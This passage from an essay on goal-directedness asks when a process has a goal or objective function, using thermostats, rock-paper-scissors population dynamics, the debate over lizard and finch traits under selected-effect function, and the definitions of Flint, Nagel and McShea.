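Byrnes proposed a similar remedy for objectives in his exchange with Fowler. Any trained network is the unique maximum of a function that equals 1 for that exact network and 0 for every other, and a rock is optimal in the same sense. Byrnes guessed that Hubinger and colleagues had required an explicitly represented objective to exclude such cases. He suggested requiring only that one can work out the function fairly directly from how the process operates, without simulating the whole process to see where it ends.

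| Process | What falls | How one finds it | Is there a goal, in ordinary terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling coffee | Squared difference from room temperature | From the law of cooling | No |
| Thermostat | Distance outside the range from 19 to 21 degrees | From the two switch settings | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors with a dud | The dud's share | From the table of who beats whom | Doubtful |
| Dog and hare | A function that is lowest on the final loop | By working out the loop first | Yes, but a different one for each animal |
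| Any flow on a compact space | Conley's function | By finding every attractor | It depends on the process |

The condition deals well with the triviality problem. A function that we can read from the mechanism remains useful when circumstances change. If the thermostat's settings move to 21 and 23, we know at once which temperatures the room will settle between. Conley's function, by contrast, may no longer apply when the dynamics of a flow change, and we may have to find all the attractors again before we can give the new function.

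The distinction isn't sharp, however. Finding the product xyz in rock-paper-scissors took some insight, and checking it took a few lines of algebra, but neither required following a path to its end. For two competing types, integrating the formula for dx/dt once gives a potential function, even when that function only describes which type is winning.

A function that meets the condition is also not sufficient for a goal, since the coffee meets it more easily than anything else in the table. In the thermostat, we first read off a pair of temperatures and then derive the function from them. The condition is therefore better as a restriction on which functions we may cite than as a test for whether there is a goal.

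### What a lizard's colour is for

Philosophers of biology have discussed a closely related question about traits. According to the *selected-effect theory*, a trait's function is what natural selection favoured it for. A cat's claws have the function of catching mice because ancestral cats with such claws caught mice and left more offspring. Supporters say that such a function also explains why the trait exists.

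Christie, Brusse and colleagues deny in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that this holds in general. They argue that when selection changes the relative fitness of the traits it acts on, the function leaves out the most important part of the explanation. One of their cases is an Australian finch with two forms. Red-headed birds are aggressive and win more nesting holes, while black-headed birds raise larger broods. About a quarter of the birds are red-headed. The function of their high testosterone would be to defeat rivals, but this doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds have it, since the function would be the same if red-headed birds had driven out all the others.

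Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that the theory aims to base statements about function on facts about evolution, not to make a function the whole explanation. It's therefore enough if the full history determines the function, even though many different histories can share the same function. The finches play a version of the Hawk-Dove game, and at its equilibrium every bird's type is a *best response*, meaning that no other type would do better given the rest of the population. Okasha counts this as adaptation, so he thinks their traits have functions.

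Okasha sees a more serious problem when a population never reaches a stable equilibrium. His example is zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, which he applies to the side-blotched lizards. Under the selected-effect theory, the orange males' aggression would have a function, because it brought them extra matings whenever orange was spreading. Okasha thinks this is wrong. He says that at any time most of the lizards use a strategy that selection is working against, and that the question of what each colour is for has "a false presupposition". Assigning functions only to traits that are useful at present wouldn't help, because functions would then appear and disappear as the population cycled.

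Okasha's claim about most of the animals doesn't hold all the way round the loop. On a narrow loop, each type always makes up about a third of the population, and two of the three types are spreading about half the time, so during those periods most individuals use a strategy that selection favours. On a wide loop, most individuals can be playing the best response. For example, if the population is 60 per cent rock, 5 per cent paper and 35 per cent scissors, and a win gains one point and a defeat loses one, the average payoffs are 0.30, 0.25 and −0.55 respectively, so rock is the best response. His conclusion still follows from his definition, which requires every individual to be playing a best response.

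A colour probably also has a function while it is declining. Christie and colleagues quote a definition by Paul Griffiths, one of the group, on which a trait's effect is a function if we need to cite it to explain why the trait's present share isn't zero. If orange males won no extra matings, they would decline even faster, so their success in taking territories helps explain why there are still as many of them as there are.

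Okasha's verdict on the lizards relies on the closed loop described in 1996. If Friedman and colleagues' fitted model is right, the colours would settle at a stable mix under constant conditions, and on Okasha's account all three would then have functions. Whether a colour has a function therefore depends on small differences in payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, making winnings slightly larger than losses turns the loop into an inward spiral, but an orange male would do the same thing in a population that loops as in one that spirals.

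None of this affects the individual animal's goal. A male whose colour is declining still pursues mates by fighting, guarding and courting. His goal, the function selection favoured his colour for, and where the shares of the colours are heading are separate questions. A cycle in the shares bears directly on the last question, and on the colour's function only if we accept Okasha's view.

Sometimes the individuals and the population move in the same direction. Okasha discusses a signalling game in which a sender sees which of several situations has occurred and signals to a receiver, and both gain if the receiver acts appropriately. Because they always get the same payoff, a change that helps one helps the other. He reports that in the basic model a perfect code always evolves when there are two equally likely situations, but with three or more the population may stop at a code that uses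 one signal for several situations.

Conversely, a population can have a stable destination that is worse for its members than any nearby alternative. Okasha mentions models in which selection drives a population to a point where individual fitness is as low as possible and pushes it back whenever it moves away.

### Loops in three accounts of goal-directedness

Three well-known accounts of goal-directedness don't require a function that keeps falling. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of states into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it. Ernest Nagel, in *Teleology Revisited* (1977), says that a system is directed towards a goal if it can reach that goal from different starting points and maintains it through compensating changes when conditions vary. He treats goals as properties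 of the system, such as the proportion of water in the blood. Daniel McShea, in *Upper-directed systems* (2012), likewise says that a goal-directed entity can find a trajectory from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. He adds that a larger structure around the entity directs it.

A system that cycles can still have a goal if the goal is defined as a target set, a property or a trajectory. For the thermostat, Flint's target set could be all the states between 19 and 21 degrees, and it doesn't matter what the system does within that set. Nagel's property would be that the room is within that range. McShea's trajectory could be the cycle itself, with the thermostat as part of the larger structure that directs the temperature.

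The accounts give different results if the guard resumes her round in the opposite direction after an interruption. Once she is walking steadily in either direction, she checks every door every 20 minutes, so she is back in Flint's target set and has restored Nagel's property. But her trajectory is different, so on McShea's account she hasn't returned to the same path, unless we describe the path loosely enough to include both directions.

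None of the three accounts treats all cycles alike. In rock-paper-scissors with rare mutation, the population returns to the same loop after a disturbance, so the loop can serve as a target or a trajectory. In the zero-sum game without mutation, a disturbance moves the population to another loop and nothing brings it back, so staying on the original loop is not a goal on any of the accounts. Fowler's conclusion about this case is the same, but for a different reason. The test in the three accounts is whether the process recovers from disturbances, and a process that returns to an earlier state can still pass it.

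A loop that attracts its surroundings does have a function that decreases towards it, so these accounts are compatible with the more modest requirement that the thermostat suggested. But the chase shows that the minimum of such a function may not be anyone's goal. The dog and the hare settle 80 metres apart and return to that distance after a disturbance, so on Flint's definition the pair is an optimising system whose target is the final loop, even though the dog wants to close the gap and the hare would be better off with a larger one.
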